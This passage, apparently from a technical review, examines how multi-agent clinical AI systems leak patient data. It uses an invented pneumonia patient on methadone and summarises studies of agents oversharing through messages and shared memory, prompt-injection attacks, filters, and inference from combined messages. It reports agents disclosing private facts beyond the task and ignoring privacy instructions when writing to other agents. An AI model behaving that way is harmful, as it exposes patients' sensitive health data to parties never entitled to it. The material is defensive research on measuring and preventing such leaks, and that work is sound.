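| Fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The starting figure is higher than DeepSeek's 2.2% in the earlier table because this experiment used all five wordings and a different mix of requests.

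These are best-case results. The researchers gave the two model gates the same criterion they had used to label the tasks, and the fixed rule applied the labels themselves, so it could hardly fail. They also used only two kinds of request to test whether the gates blocked needed calls, and never let an agent try again after a refusal. The experiment does show that a gate can apply a clear criterion reliably, but the hospital still has to write that criterion.

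None of the three agents needs names or insurance numbers, so a fixed rule is enough to protect them. The simplest rule is not to give the agents the tool that retrieves this data. Lee and colleagues likewise recommend limiting tools by type of task where possible, and using a model to decide access only when software has to work out the purpose of a request from free text. Using a model adds delay, and if an outside company runs the model, that company also receives the request and the agent's reasoning.

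A fixed rule works less well for methadone, because the diagnosis agent needs the drug's name for some patients with breathing trouble and not for others. A gate would have to judge the agent's reason for asking. The study offers little guidance on this because it tested single agents rather than teams and counted only direct identifiers. The researchers also decided which tasks needed identifiers without asking clinicians to check, and they note that their clean split between identifiers and clinical data wouldn't hold for free-text notes.

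Any gate will sometimes refuse a call that the patient's care depends on. Lee and colleagues want every refusal to have an override that someone must justify and the system must log, because people look for ways around controls they can't override. If the man's breathing slows and the gate won't release the name of the drug, the physician should be able to release it herself in a few seconds. The hospital should review these overrides every month or so. If physicians keep releasing the same field to the same agent, the table is probably wrong.

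## How records leak through messages and shared memory

The medication agent has permission to read the man's methadone record, but its EHR credentials can't stop it from repeating the record to an agent without that permission. Such leaks can happen without an attacker, whenever one agent hands work to another.

### Two ways to delegate one task

Suppose the medication agent has reported the QT problem to the coordinator, which now asks the treatment agent for a new plan. By this time the coordinator has every agent's findings, and the easiest way to delegate is to paste them all in:

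> Please revise the antibiotic plan for [full name], born [date], record number [number]. He is 46, has had four days of fever and cough, has pneumonia on X-ray and needs admission. He has no drug allergies and his kidney function is normal. He takes 90 mg of methadone daily from an opioid treatment programme and missed this morning's dose. Azithromycin and methadone both lengthen the QT interval. The programme record and nursing notes follow.

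It could send this instead:

> Please revise the antibiotic plan for case 17. The patient is an adult who needs admission for pneumonia without complications. They have no drug allergies, and their kidney function is normal. Keep ceftriaxone, but replace azithromycin with a drug that does not lengthen the QT interval.

Either way, the treatment agent answers "ceftriaxone and doxycycline", and the physician's summary lists those two drugs. A privacy officer who read only the summary would find nothing wrong. But the long message discloses the man's name and addiction treatment to the outside company that runs the model. If the treatment agent also saves the message to shared memory as background, the agent that books his follow-up appointment can read it next week.

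The coordinator can overshare without being told to, because it has to guess what the recipient needs. Leaving out an important fact could spoil the plan, while including an unneeded one causes no visible problem. Common software makes this worse. El Yagoubi and colleagues examined four popular frameworks for building agent teams and found that none had a built-in way to filter messages between agents. In CrewAI, messages include the full context of the task. In MetaGPT, every agent can see every other agent's messages, and in AutoGPT, any step can read anything in memory.

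### Summaries that keep the fact and lose the rule

Telling the coordinator to be brief is a weaker fix than it sounds. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent summarises a conversation for another. Each conversation contains facts the next agent needs, sensitive context it doesn't need, and rules about that context, such as "do not include in the final report". A language model scored how well the summary preserved the needed facts and the rules, from 0 (gone) to 1 (intact).

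GPT-5-mini's ordinary summaries scored 0.95 for keeping the rules and 0.99 for keeping the needed facts. When the researchers capped summaries at 25 words, the score for rules fell to 0.69, while the score for facts stayed at almost 1. DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen3-32B lost more of the rules (0.58 and 0.56) but also kept nearly all the facts.

The Part 2 label on the methadone record is a rule of this kind. A medication agent that has to summarise the programme's record in one line will probably keep "methadone 90 mg daily", because the dose affects the QT interval, but it may well drop the label.

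The wording of the rule also affects how often an agent discloses sensitive information. Wang and colleagues gave the next agent a sensitive fact and rules of different strength, then counted how often it disclosed the fact in 48 attempts. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini.

| Rule sent with the fact | Disclosed word for word or nearly so | Disclosed, counting paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
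| None | 44 | 48 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 44 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" it | 6 | 10 |
| A statement that it is confidential | 2 | 8 |
| "Do not disclose" it | 2 | 2 |

So an instruction like "do not tell the treatment agent that he takes methadone" would probably help the man a good deal, while "handle sensitively" would do little. An agent that receives no rule is unlikely to add one. The researchers read 40 summaries of facts that came without a rule, and only three contained any new caution.

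Lost rules explain only some of the leaks. In a comparison with no handoff, GPT-5-mini read the original conversation with every rule in place and still leaked in 20 of 48 attempts.

### What AgentLeak measured

AgentLeak, the source of the seven channels and the allowed set, is the largest measurement of these leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and ran each one on five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each run did the same task twice, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. They excluded 21 runs that timed out or left incomplete records, leaving 4,979.

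The median scenario has 29 sensitive fields, and the task requires three of them. Two subject experts independently rated every field from 1 ("definitely not required") to 4 ("definitely required"), and a field entered the allowed set only if both rated it at least 3. The healthcare experts were compliance officers, and they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). A channel counted as leaking if it carried even one field outside the allowed set.

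The final answer leaked in 27.2% of two-agent runs, against 43.2% of single-agent runs. This difference alone doesn't justify splitting the work, because messages between the two agents leaked in 68.8% of runs and shared memory in 46.7%. Every run with a memory leak also had a leak in a message or the final answer, so memory repeated leaks more than it created new ones. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the more structured prompts in the two-agent version may partly explain its lower rate of leaks in final answers.

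In healthcare, the final answer leaked protected data in 24.7% of runs, and messages leaked it in 87.1%. In 62.4% of healthcare runs, a message or memory entry leaked data but the final answer did not, the highest rate of the four domains. Half of all scenarios included an attack, such as instructions hidden in a document. About 80% of the tracked attacks extracted at least one protected field.

The choice of model made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked through messages in 28.1% of runs and Mistral Large in 96.2%. El Yagoubi and colleagues blame the design of agent teams more than any particular model, since all five models leaked more through messages than through answers. That is partly fair, but a hospital could apparently have cut message leaks by more than two-thirds by switching from Mistral Large to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

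### Defences that watch the wrong place

The team then tested common privacy defences on a smaller set of scenarios without attacks.

| Defence | Final answer leaks | Messages or memory leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Privacy instruction in the prompt | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for agents | 22% | 28% |
| Filter on the final answer | 1% | 31% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |

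The last two are Meta's off-the-shelf safety filters. A filter on the final answer almost eliminates leaks there but doesn't prevent leaks in messages between agents, because it doesn't check them. The failure of the privacy instruction is more worrying because the agents did receive it. They followed it fairly often when writing to the user but hardly ever when writing to each other.

El Yagoubi and colleagues therefore built an interceptor, a program that checks each message and memory entry before it reaches its destination and masks every sensitive field not allowed on that channel. In 120 scenarios, leaks through messages and memory fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, a loss of 4.7 points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.2), mostly in scenarios where one agent needed data from another. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, agents completed only 35% to 65% of tasks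 when settings blocked all sharing of sensitive data, so selective masking is the better approach.

The researchers suggest that healthcare organisations would probably accept a loss of about five points in return for compliance. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on which tasks fail. A missed appointment slot is a nuisance, but if the interceptor masks the one drug the medication agent needed to see, the patient may get azithromycin on top of methadone. The interceptor also had an advantage in the test because it started with a complete list of sensitive and allowed fields for every scenario, which a hospital has to write itself.

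### How far to trust the figures

In AgentLeak's tests, about 60% of the runs that leaked data had no leak in the final answer, and in healthcare about 72% did not. An audit of final answers alone would miss these leaks. AgentLeak reports that such checks "miss 41.7% of violations", but that figure is a share of all runs, including those in which nothing leaked, so it understates the problem.

The study's definition of a leak has the opposite effect, because it counts any sharing between agents beyond the allowed set, even if both agents run on the same server and nobody outside sees the message. The large experiment also recorded only whether each channel leaked, not how many fields did. A message with one extra phone number counts the same as one with a complete chart, so the 87.1% measures how often healthcare agents overshared but not how badly.

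The healthcare tasks are also a poor match for the man's case because they are largely administrative: booking appointments, processing insurance claims, coordinating care and handling laboratory results. An agent that books an appointment can do so with three of 29 fields. The medication agent needs ten of the sixteen rows in the access table, two of them as derived facts, so many messages that would count as leaks in AgentLeak would be appropriate for it. Compliance officers may also define appropriate sharing more narrowly than a pharmacist would.

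In a separate test of the four frameworks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs, far below the rate in the main experiment. The absence of attacks doesn't explain the gap, although El Yagoubi and colleagues say it does, because attack-free runs in the main experiment leaked through messages at a rate of 69.3%, slightly above the overall rate. The tests must differ in some other way, perhaps in their scenarios or in how the team set up the agents. The defence table is also inconsistent with the main experiment, where messages and memory leaked more often than the final answer. With no defence, the table shows the final answer leaking more often than either.

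The safest conclusion is that agents overshare often, in from under a third to over two-thirds of runs, depending on details the paper leaves unclear. The evidence for the interceptor is also limited, because the team tested it only in the set-up with fewer leaks. A hospital can't take its own rate from the paper, so it would have to measure that rate and check its detector for errors.

All five models date from 2024, too, and the teams had only two agents. The pneumonia case has four.

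### How other agents change what an agent tells

In AgentLeak, one agent delegates a task and another carries it out. Agents in a real team also question each other, and several studies from 2026 suggest that how much information an agent leaks depends on the other agent's behaviour.

Models can leak private data more often when they are told that an AI agent, rather than a person, will receive the reply. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, gave four of the same 2024 models a set of private data, a policy and a request, and changed only the sentence that described who would receive the reply. For healthcare data, the models leaked in 59% of replies to a person and 83% of replies to an AI agent. Asking for the reply in a fixed data format (JSON) lowered the rate for AI agents to 71.5%.

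These rates are high because the researchers wrote requests meant to draw data out; with ordinary requests, models leaked 12% of the time. In a follow-up, GPT-4o also disclosed more to a human software engineer than to an ordinary user, and almost as much as to an agent. So the cause may be the technical setting more than the recipient being a machine. The effect did not replicate on Llama 3.3 70B.

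Models seem more likely to reveal private information to someone with a plausible reason for asking than to someone with a plausible job title. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated conversations in which one model held private information and another tried to get it. In one scenario, a member of a shop's marketing team asks for a customer's home address after a purchase. The shop needs the address, but only its delivery team is entitled to it. Models revealed the information more often in cases like this than when the asker had a suitable job but nothing in the conversation called for the information.

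In the hospital, the equivalent would be a booking agent that asks for a list of the man's medicines "so that the pharmacy can finish its check". The pharmacy is running a check, but the booking agent has no part in it.

Agents also leak more in longer conversations. In 4,410 simulated dialogues, *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) found that leaks rose by up to three times when two agents exchanged six turns instead of one. Recipients that reasoned step by step before replying drew out more private information than versions of the same models that didn't. Senders that passed on more of what the task required also leaked more. The models were fairly small and free for anyone to download, so the size of these effects may not carry over to the best commercial models.

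An agent may also leak private information because another agent just did. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) describes an experiment that put 2,533 agents on an imitation of Reddit for 25 simulated days, each with a private profile of an invented person. A reply leaked something from its author's profile 12.8% of the time if the reply before it had leaked, and 1.6% if it hadn't. The researchers call this contagion, but some of the difference probably comes from the subject of the thread. Over 16% of posts leaked in a forum for introductions, compared with under 2% in forums about technical matters, so leaks would cluster even if the agents ignored one another.

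In a more controlled test on the same platform, instructing the models to keep private information private cut the number of posts that leaked it from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

None of these four studies tested a clinical team, and a forum is very different from an emergency department. But in shared memory, as in a forum thread, each agent reads what the others wrote before adding its own entry. If the diagnosis agent's entry begins with the man's name and history, later agents may treat that as the normal style. A hospital can guard against most of these effects with little effort by limiting how many times agents may exchange messages and giving those messages a fixed form. How the agents are connected also matters. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) examines this topic, which belongs with the filtering of messages.

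### Do newer models do better?

Nobody seems to have rerun AgentLeak on the models of late 2026. The closest substitute is the benchmark in *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), which covers eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In its 265 scenarios, several colleagues share one agent system that has to make a decision at work. Some facts are necessary for the decision and others should not be used in it. All the agents had a strong instruction to protect privacy.

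When a coordinator passed messages between the agents, the agents shared an average of 26.4% of the facts that were improper to share. Claude Sonnet 5 shared the least, at 12.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 15.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 16.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 18.1%. Kimi K2.5 shared the most, at 57.9%. A fact counted as shared if it leaked in any of three attempts. These percentages are shares of facts, while AgentLeak's are shares of runs, so comparing them can't show how much models have improved.

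In one task, which is close to the man's case, agents for a physician, a physiotherapist, a social worker and others must decide whether a patient can leave hospital and with what support. When the agents messaged each other directly, they leaked between 3.2% and 21.4% of the facts they should not have shared, depending on the model. But they also collected only 34% to 70% of the facts they needed, so they may have leaked less partly because they failed to ask for information. No model reached the right decision more than 40% of the time.

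Gupta and colleagues also looked at which facts leak, using a single agent that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent shared 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task. It shared 35.7% of private details attached to a necessary fact, such as the medical appointment that explains why someone can't attend a meeting, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but weren't.

A current model would probably leave the man's counselling sessions out of a message about antibiotics. It is more likely to disclose his methadone, because that detail is attached to the QT instruction as the reason for it.

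The same study shows why an auditor shouldn't look at messages alone. When the team gave agents on GPT-5.6 Sol both private and shared memory, the share of improper facts in their messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%. The agents also sent fewer messages, because they could look things up in memory. But the leaks moved into memory, and the share of restricted facts that reached someone who shouldn't have them rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. Memory also helped agents find 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed.

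Slightly older models show the same weakness inside a single team. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without privacy instructions. When one person's own agents worked together, such as a health agent and a dinner-planning agent, they gave away or hinted at 40% to 67% of the private items. When an agent dealt with other people or their agents, it gave away or hinted at 14% to 30%. Models seem to leak less to outsiders than to agents on the same team, which fits AgentLeak's main result.

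Wang and Jiang also found that a common remedy, giving agents a list of safe substitutes, increased leaks in some settings because agents brought up subjects they would otherwise have left alone. One substitute for a cancer diagnosis was "has some health considerations that limit activity." A hospital that teaches its coordinator to write "heart rhythm precaution" in place of "methadone" should check that the phrase doesn't appear in messages about meals and transport.

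An agent can't repeat what it hasn't read, so the restraint that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed in the tests by Lee and colleagues should help. Those tests used single agents, though, and the medication agent has to read about the methadone to do its job.

### The care team objection

Many clinicians would object to calling any of this a leak. When a hospital pharmacist tells a physician that a patient takes methadone, nobody has violated the patient's privacy. Both owe him a duty of confidence, hospital policy may let both read his whole chart, and he would expect them to talk. If the agents are that team's tools, an unnecessary fact in a message between them reaches no one new. Colleagues also tell each other more than they strictly need to because it is safer, and on this view the 87.1% mostly shows agents sharing information as good colleagues do.

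El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between sharing more than a task requires, the extra risk from having more copies, and an actual breach, in which data reach someone unauthorised. AgentLeak measures oversharing, and they don't claim that every instance is a breach. They accept that an organisation may tolerate oversharing if it fully trusts its agents and secures its logs. But they argue that data protection law can forbid it even when no outsider sees the data, and that an intruder who takes over one agent gets everything the others have sent it.

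The objection is fairly strong for messages between the diagnosis and medication agents, at least in the United States. Both agents run on the hospital's servers and serve the same physician, and HIPAA leaves the hospital some room to decide what each may see. The objection is weaker in Europe, where the GDPR's data minimisation rule applies to each step of the work.

The comparison with a human care team fails for the treatment agent because the patient wouldn't recognise the company that runs the model as part of his care team. It also fails for the agent that books his appointments, because human teams share information by role. A pharmacist who would readily discuss his methadone with the physician wouldn't mention it to the appointments desk. Messages between agents can also leave a word-for-word copy in a memory that other agents can search months later, which a spoken remark doesn't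 do.

A single leak rate therefore combines different kinds of events. If the long message about the man goes to the outside company, the hospital may have to explain it to a regulator. If the booking agent finds the same text in shared memory, the hospital has broken its own access policy. If the medication agent receives it, little has changed, because that agent could have read most of it in the chart. AgentLeak's published results don't separate these cases, so a hospital that runs a similar test should record who received each surplus fact and where the recipient's model runs.

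## Filtering messages by recipient, and what can still be inferred

A filter on messages between agents can remove every sensitive value it finds, or it can check who will receive each message and remove only what that recipient isn't allowed to see. Deleting the man's methadone dose from every message keeps it from the outside company that runs the treatment agent's model, but also from the physician, who needs it to judge the plan.

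Checking the recipient avoids that problem, but it requires a correct list of who may receive what, and software that recognises a fact however an agent words it. Even with this check, a recipient may be able to work out a withheld fact from messages that never mention it.

### More agents, more recipients

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram tested how a team's arrangement affects where private data goes. They took 485 scenarios from AgentLeak, of which 100 (about 21%) are medical, and ran each one in six arrangements. In a star, a coordinator exchanges messages with each worker. In a peer-to-peer team, every agent can message every other. In the hierarchy, a coordinator directs two deputies, who direct four workers between them. Each scenario had one protected value, and any agent added to the original two had no right to receive it.

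| Arrangement | Agents | Runs in which an added agent received the value |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0% |
| Star | 7 | 35.3% |
| Peer-to-peer | 4 | 45.6% |
| Peer-to-peer | 7 | 44.1% |
| Peer-to-peer | 10 | 44.7% |
| Hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

These figures come from runs without an attacker. With an attacker inside the system, the hierarchy's rate rose to 52.2%, the highest of the six arrangements. The share of scenarios with at least one leak anywhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% in every arrangement, so adding agents changed who received the value but hardly changed whether it leaked.

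The 0% is true by definition, since a team of two has no added agents. The comparison between the three teams of seven is more informative: how the agents were connected made a difference of about 15 points. The value reportedly reached some unauthorised recipient in 84% to 86% of scenarios, which is more than the share with any leak, and the published definitions don't explain how that could happen.

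The ranking of arrangements also depends on the model and the software. All the figures above come from Qwen3-32B running in LangGraph, a common framework for building agent teams. In the larger teams, GPT-5-mini passed the value to an added agent in 57% to 66% of runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 9% to 12%. Neither had its highest rate in the hierarchy. When Ogundoyin and Ikram moved Qwen3-32B to another framework, AutoGen, the hierarchy's rate halved to 24.7%.

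The likely reason is how the two frameworks carry information. AutoGen's agents retell information to one another, and the value was often lost along the way. It reached an added agent in 34.0% of runs when one was a single step away, but in only 2.8% when all of them were further away. LangGraph's agents read a shared state, and distance gave no protection (55.9% and 60.3%, respectively). So placing the booking agent several steps from the medication agent does little to protect the man if both read the same state.

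When one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, the reply or the exchange around it disclosed the value in 25.9% of turns, compared with under 3% for every other kind of turn. These disclosures are hard to filter because the reply may not contain a sensitive word. If the booking agent asks "he's on methadone, correct?", the answer "yes" is enough to confirm the medication.

### Detect, decide, transform

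Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter, RECONS, processes each message sent between agents in three steps. For example, the medication agent might write to the treatment agent: "[Full name], record [number], takes 90 mg of methadone, so avoid azithromycin."

1. **Detect.** Pattern rules look for values with a recognisable shape, such as record numbers and dates. A smaller model trained to spot names and similar items adds what the rules miss. A language model then looks for facts that appear only in ordinary prose, such as a diagnosis.
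2. **Decide.** RECONS looks up whether the policy lets this recipient have each value. The physician may have the dose and the treatment agent may not.
3. **Transform.** The filter replaces each unauthorised value in a way that suits its type. The record number becomes another number of the same format, which the hospital can decrypt later. The name becomes a consistent pseudonym. A model rewrites the passage about methadone, and another checks whether the new wording still gives the fact away. After three failed attempts, the filter deletes the passage.

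Rewriting is the hardest of these. During development, the rewriting model changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "pending legal matter", and the checking model still counted it as a disclosure. Similarly, "takes a long-acting opioid" would be less specific but still disclose private information about the man.

The main test used 405 scenarios that had played no part in tuning the filter.

| Filter | Unauthorised disclosures that remained | Authorised disclosures kept |
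|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0% (as published) |
| Presidio, an open-source redaction tool | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Redact every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS let through slightly more than blanket redaction did. Its advantage is in what it keeps, but the evidence for that is thin. Recipients were entitled to only 303 of the 34,884 values in the test, and the difference between the two filters comes from 10 scenarios. The 0% in the top row is also odd, because an unfiltered message should keep everything, so the measure needs checking.

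A further comparison suggests that checking the recipient added little. Ogundoyin and Ikram replaced the check with a fixed list of permitted fields, the same for every recipient. The filter still kept every authorised disclosure, and 29.81% of unauthorised ones remained. Most of the gain over blanket redaction therefore came from having a list of permitted fields. I still expect the recipient to matter more in a hospital, where one agent may need to know a dose that another should not see, but this test contained few such cases.

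Missed detections caused 95.5% of the disclosures that remained after filtering. RECONS most often missed contextual facts such as diagnoses, which are common in medical records. After filtering, 55.7% of unauthorised disclosures of these facts remained, compared with 23.3% for identifiers such as account numbers and 17.6% for names and addresses. RECONS would probably hide the man's record number but could easily miss "goes to the clinic every morning for his dose". Most of the other failures came from channels such as tool inputs, logs and files, where the software couldn't identify a recipient to check.

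### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

Somebody also has to write the policy that the filter looks up. A hospital would save a lot of work if a language model could write it, or could instead judge each transfer as it came.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering by recipient on 105 synthetic documents and 24 invented people, including patients, doctors, nurses and billing staff. Each person requested every document, for a total of 2,520 decisions. A fixed gate outside the model made each decision based on the person's role, the setting in which they held it, the patients assigned to them and the document's label. The gate did not use the wording of the request, so rephrasing it could not change the decision.

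When a person wrote the labels, the gate made all 2,520 decisions correctly, which shows only that the software worked. Six models then wrote the labels, one of them in two settings. They chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents, but matched the list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%.

A wrong list doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Depending on the model, the gate released between 9 and 64 of the 2,261 transfers it should have refused, at most 2.8%. It also refused between 26 and 100 of the 259 it should have allowed, up to 39%. In a hospital, wrongly refusing a transfer could be the more dangerous error, for example if it kept the drug list from the medication agent.

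The models' labels were also inconsistent. When the models labelled the same documents five times from identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. Larger models were not reliably better, and taking a majority vote of the five attempts didn't help much. Thornton and colleagues explain that a document's text can show how sensitive it is, but not which staff a particular clinic has decided to trust with it. A newer model would also lack that information unless someone gave it the clinic's policy.

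Models also made mistakes when asked to judge transfers directly. On 214 cases based on HIPAA court decisions, the most accurate model agreed with the court 87.8% of the time but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

One person wrote the study's correct labels, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, although that can't explain why the models changed their own answers. The labels also cover whole documents, while a message may contain one permitted fact and one forbidden one. Thornton and colleagues suggest letting a model draft the description of a document and having an accountable person approve who may receive it. They haven't tested this, but it fits the man's case well. A model can suggest that a note concerns addiction treatment, and the pharmacist and privacy officer can decide which agents may see it.

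### A form in place of a paragraph

Fixed rules are easiest to apply to messages with fixed fields. Free text has to go through a detector, which was the weakest part of RECONS. If a message has no field for the drug's name, there is much less to detect.

Wang and colleagues, whose experiments showed summaries losing privacy rules, also tried attaching a machine-readable list of who could receive each fact. With a correct list, which the researchers built from the test's answer key, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B each leaked in none of 48 attempts. With a deliberately corrupted list, leaks returned to 44 of 48, the same as with no rule.

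A form can also limit what happens to a message after delivery. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes Minimum-Necessary Communication, a protocol that attaches a contract to each message. The contract specifies the purpose, the recipient, the permitted fields, how long the message lasts, where it may go next and whether anyone may save it to memory. A separate program checks these terms at every step. An agent that writes a new message from an old one can tighten the terms but can't loosen them. In paired tests with identical wording, the protocol blocked later forwarding, logging and storage that an ordinary filter allowed.

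For the man with pneumonia, the medication agent could fill in one form for the treatment agent and another for the physician:

| Field | To the treatment agent | To the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 17 | The man's chart |
| Purpose | Revise the antibiotic plan | Review the antibiotic plan |
| Drug to replace | Azithromycin | Azithromycin |
| Instruction, from a fixed list | Avoid drugs that lengthen the QT interval | Avoid drugs that lengthen the QT interval |
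| Reason | No such field | Takes methadone, 90 mg daily |
| Source label | No such field | Part 2 record |
| Expires | When the new plan arrives | When she signs or rejects the plan |
| Forwarding | Only to the contracted model company | None |
| Memory | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Log | Time, case and type of form | Time, case and type of form |

The hospital's software can enforce these terms only on its own systems. Once the left-hand form reaches the company, its expiry and logging depend on the contract.

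The fields also need to be narrow. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which describes software that trims personal data from tool requests, gives the example of a weather service that requires a location but needs only the city. An "instruction" field that accepts free text will sooner or later contain "avoid QT drugs because of his methadone".

A form can also leak information through what it leaves out. If the medication agent normally gives a reason, such as "takes amiodarone", and omits it only when the drug is sensitive, the recipient can infer from a missing reason that the man takes a sensitive drug.

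*Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in invented purchasing, staffing and medical-referral tasks. Each case had one of four secrets. An attacker program guessed the secret correctly 26% of the time before reading any messages. When messages omitted the secret but kept the facts around it, the attacker was right every time. When software that knew the secret chose the safest-looking wording for each case, the attacker was right 48.7% of the time, because the choice of wording depended on the secret. When each type of request had one fixed form, the attacker's accuracy fell to 21.6%, no better than before it read any messages.

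The perfect score exaggerates the danger because the researchers wrote a small set of clues by hand and used the same ones to train and test the attacker. The result still supports the hospital leaving the reason out for every patient. However, the fixed form protects only against clues in the wording. Xu and colleagues state that the permitted fields may also reveal information, and in the man's case the QT instruction does.

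### What messages reveal together

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, distinguishes inference, where an unstated fact can be worked out from a single message, from composition, where doing so takes two or more messages. According to the survey, step-by-step controls address composition less than any other outcome.

Information theory explains why. Let *S* be the secret, here whether the man is in opioid treatment, and let *O* be a message. The mutual information *I(S;O)* measures how much, on average, reading the message reduces uncertainty about the secret. If it is zero, the message reveals nothing about the secret.

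Suppose an agent writes *O* using only some data *X*. Then:

*I(S;O) ≤ I(S;X)*

By the data-processing inequality, summarising or rewording data can lose information about the secret but can't add any. If the treatment agent has received only "avoid drugs that lengthen the QT interval", nothing it writes from that instruction can reveal more about the methadone than the instruction did. This is a good reason to withhold data early instead of cleaning up messages later.

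For two messages, the chain rule applies:

*I(S;O₁,O₂) = I(S;O₁) + I(S;O₂|O₁)*

The last term measures what the message *O₂* adds for someone who has already read *O₁*. It is never negative, so two messages together reveal at least as much as either one, and usually more. But they can't reveal more than the record the agents wrote them from.

Sometimes nearly all the information comes from combining sources. For example, anyone with one list that matches case numbers to names and another that matches case numbers to drugs can look up who takes methadone, which neither list shows on its own.

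### Working out the methadone

In this invented example, 1% of the hospital's emergency patients are in opioid treatment, and the outside company knows this rate. The medication agent sends "avoid QT-prolonging drugs" for 90% of patients in treatment and 5% of the others, so the instruction is 18 times as likely for a patient in treatment as for one who is not.

Later that night, the man's chest pain gets worse and the treatment agent suggests a painkiller. The medication agent replies "avoid partial opioid agonists", which include buprenorphine, because these drugs can cause sudden withdrawal in someone who takes methadone. If it sends this warning for 80% of patients in treatment and 2% of the others, the warning is 40 times as likely for a patient in treatment.

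| Out of 100,000 patients | In opioid treatment | Not in treatment | Chance that one of them is in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Those with the QT instruction | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Those with both instructions | 720 | 99 | 88% |

The same calculation in odds starts at 1 to 99, and multiplying by 18 and then by 40 gives 720 to 99. The painkiller instruction alone would have raised the chance that the man is in treatment to 29%. Either message by itself leaves it more likely than not that he isn't, but together they raise the chance that he is to nearly nine in ten, even though neither names a drug he takes.

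The company begins with 0.081 bits of uncertainty about a patient. By the chain rule, learning whether the QT instruction appears removes 41% of that on average, and then learning whether the painkiller instruction appears removes another 30%. These averages include the patients who receive neither instruction, whose privacy hardly changes. A hospital that monitored only the average could miss how much the company had learned about this man.

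Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, both among patients in treatment and among the rest, having one instruction doesn't make the other more likely. That is doubtful here, because some people take methadone for chronic pain and would trigger both instructions without being in treatment for addiction. If 10% of the patients not in treatment who had the QT instruction also received the painkiller instruction, instead of 2%, the final figure would fall to 59%, which is still far too high to say the messages conceal his treatment.

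The hospital could avoid sending the QT instruction. For every adult with pneumonia, it could ask the outside model for several suitable antibiotic plans in order of preference, and the medication agent, running on the hospital's own servers, could choose the first safe one. A request that doesn't vary with the patient's medicines reveals nothing about those medicines beyond what the clinical details already suggest, but the outside model then can't take the drug interaction into account.

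Another option is a running limit on risk. The longer version of the MNC protocol keeps a ledger of how much each message raises the estimated risk and stops when the total reaches a set budget. This might allow the QT instruction and block the painkiller one. The hospital can't just drop a warning that the man needs, but the protocol can instead pass the question to a trusted program or ask a person for approval, so it would make sense to choose his painkiller locally. The company can combine the clues only if it can tell that both messages concern the same patient, which the next section covers.

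### Do such combinations happen in practice?

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) built 119 scenarios in which several agents each held a harmless table, such as customer numbers with names or customer numbers with purchases. An attacking agent questioned them one at a time and tried to combine the answers. Other questions required combining answers in the same way for a harmless purpose, so a defence that refused everything would score badly.

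Each pair of figures gives the share of sensitive attempts that failed, followed by the share of harmless ones that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step before answering | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Estimate what the questioner already knows | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Pool past questions and answers, then vote | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

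In the voting defence, one vote to refuse was enough. Patil and colleagues favour it as the best balance, although by their own combined score it came first only for Gemini. GPT-5 did about as well when each agent just had a list of forbidden combinations and a record of earlier questions (92.1% and 64.0%). A hospital could write such a list for its most common sensitive conditions. But pooling the agents' histories creates another shared store of patient data to protect.

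These rates are weak evidence of how often combinations occur by accident, because the researchers designed every sensitive scenario so that the pieces would fit together and gave the attacker a correct plan for collecting them.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also ran 179,098 tests of whether someone could recover a withheld value from their agents' ordinary messages, using a single channel, two channels or two agents' combined views. A model flagged 550 possible cases, but a manual check confirmed none of them. In most of the flagged two-agent cases, for example, the messages contained no sign of the true value.

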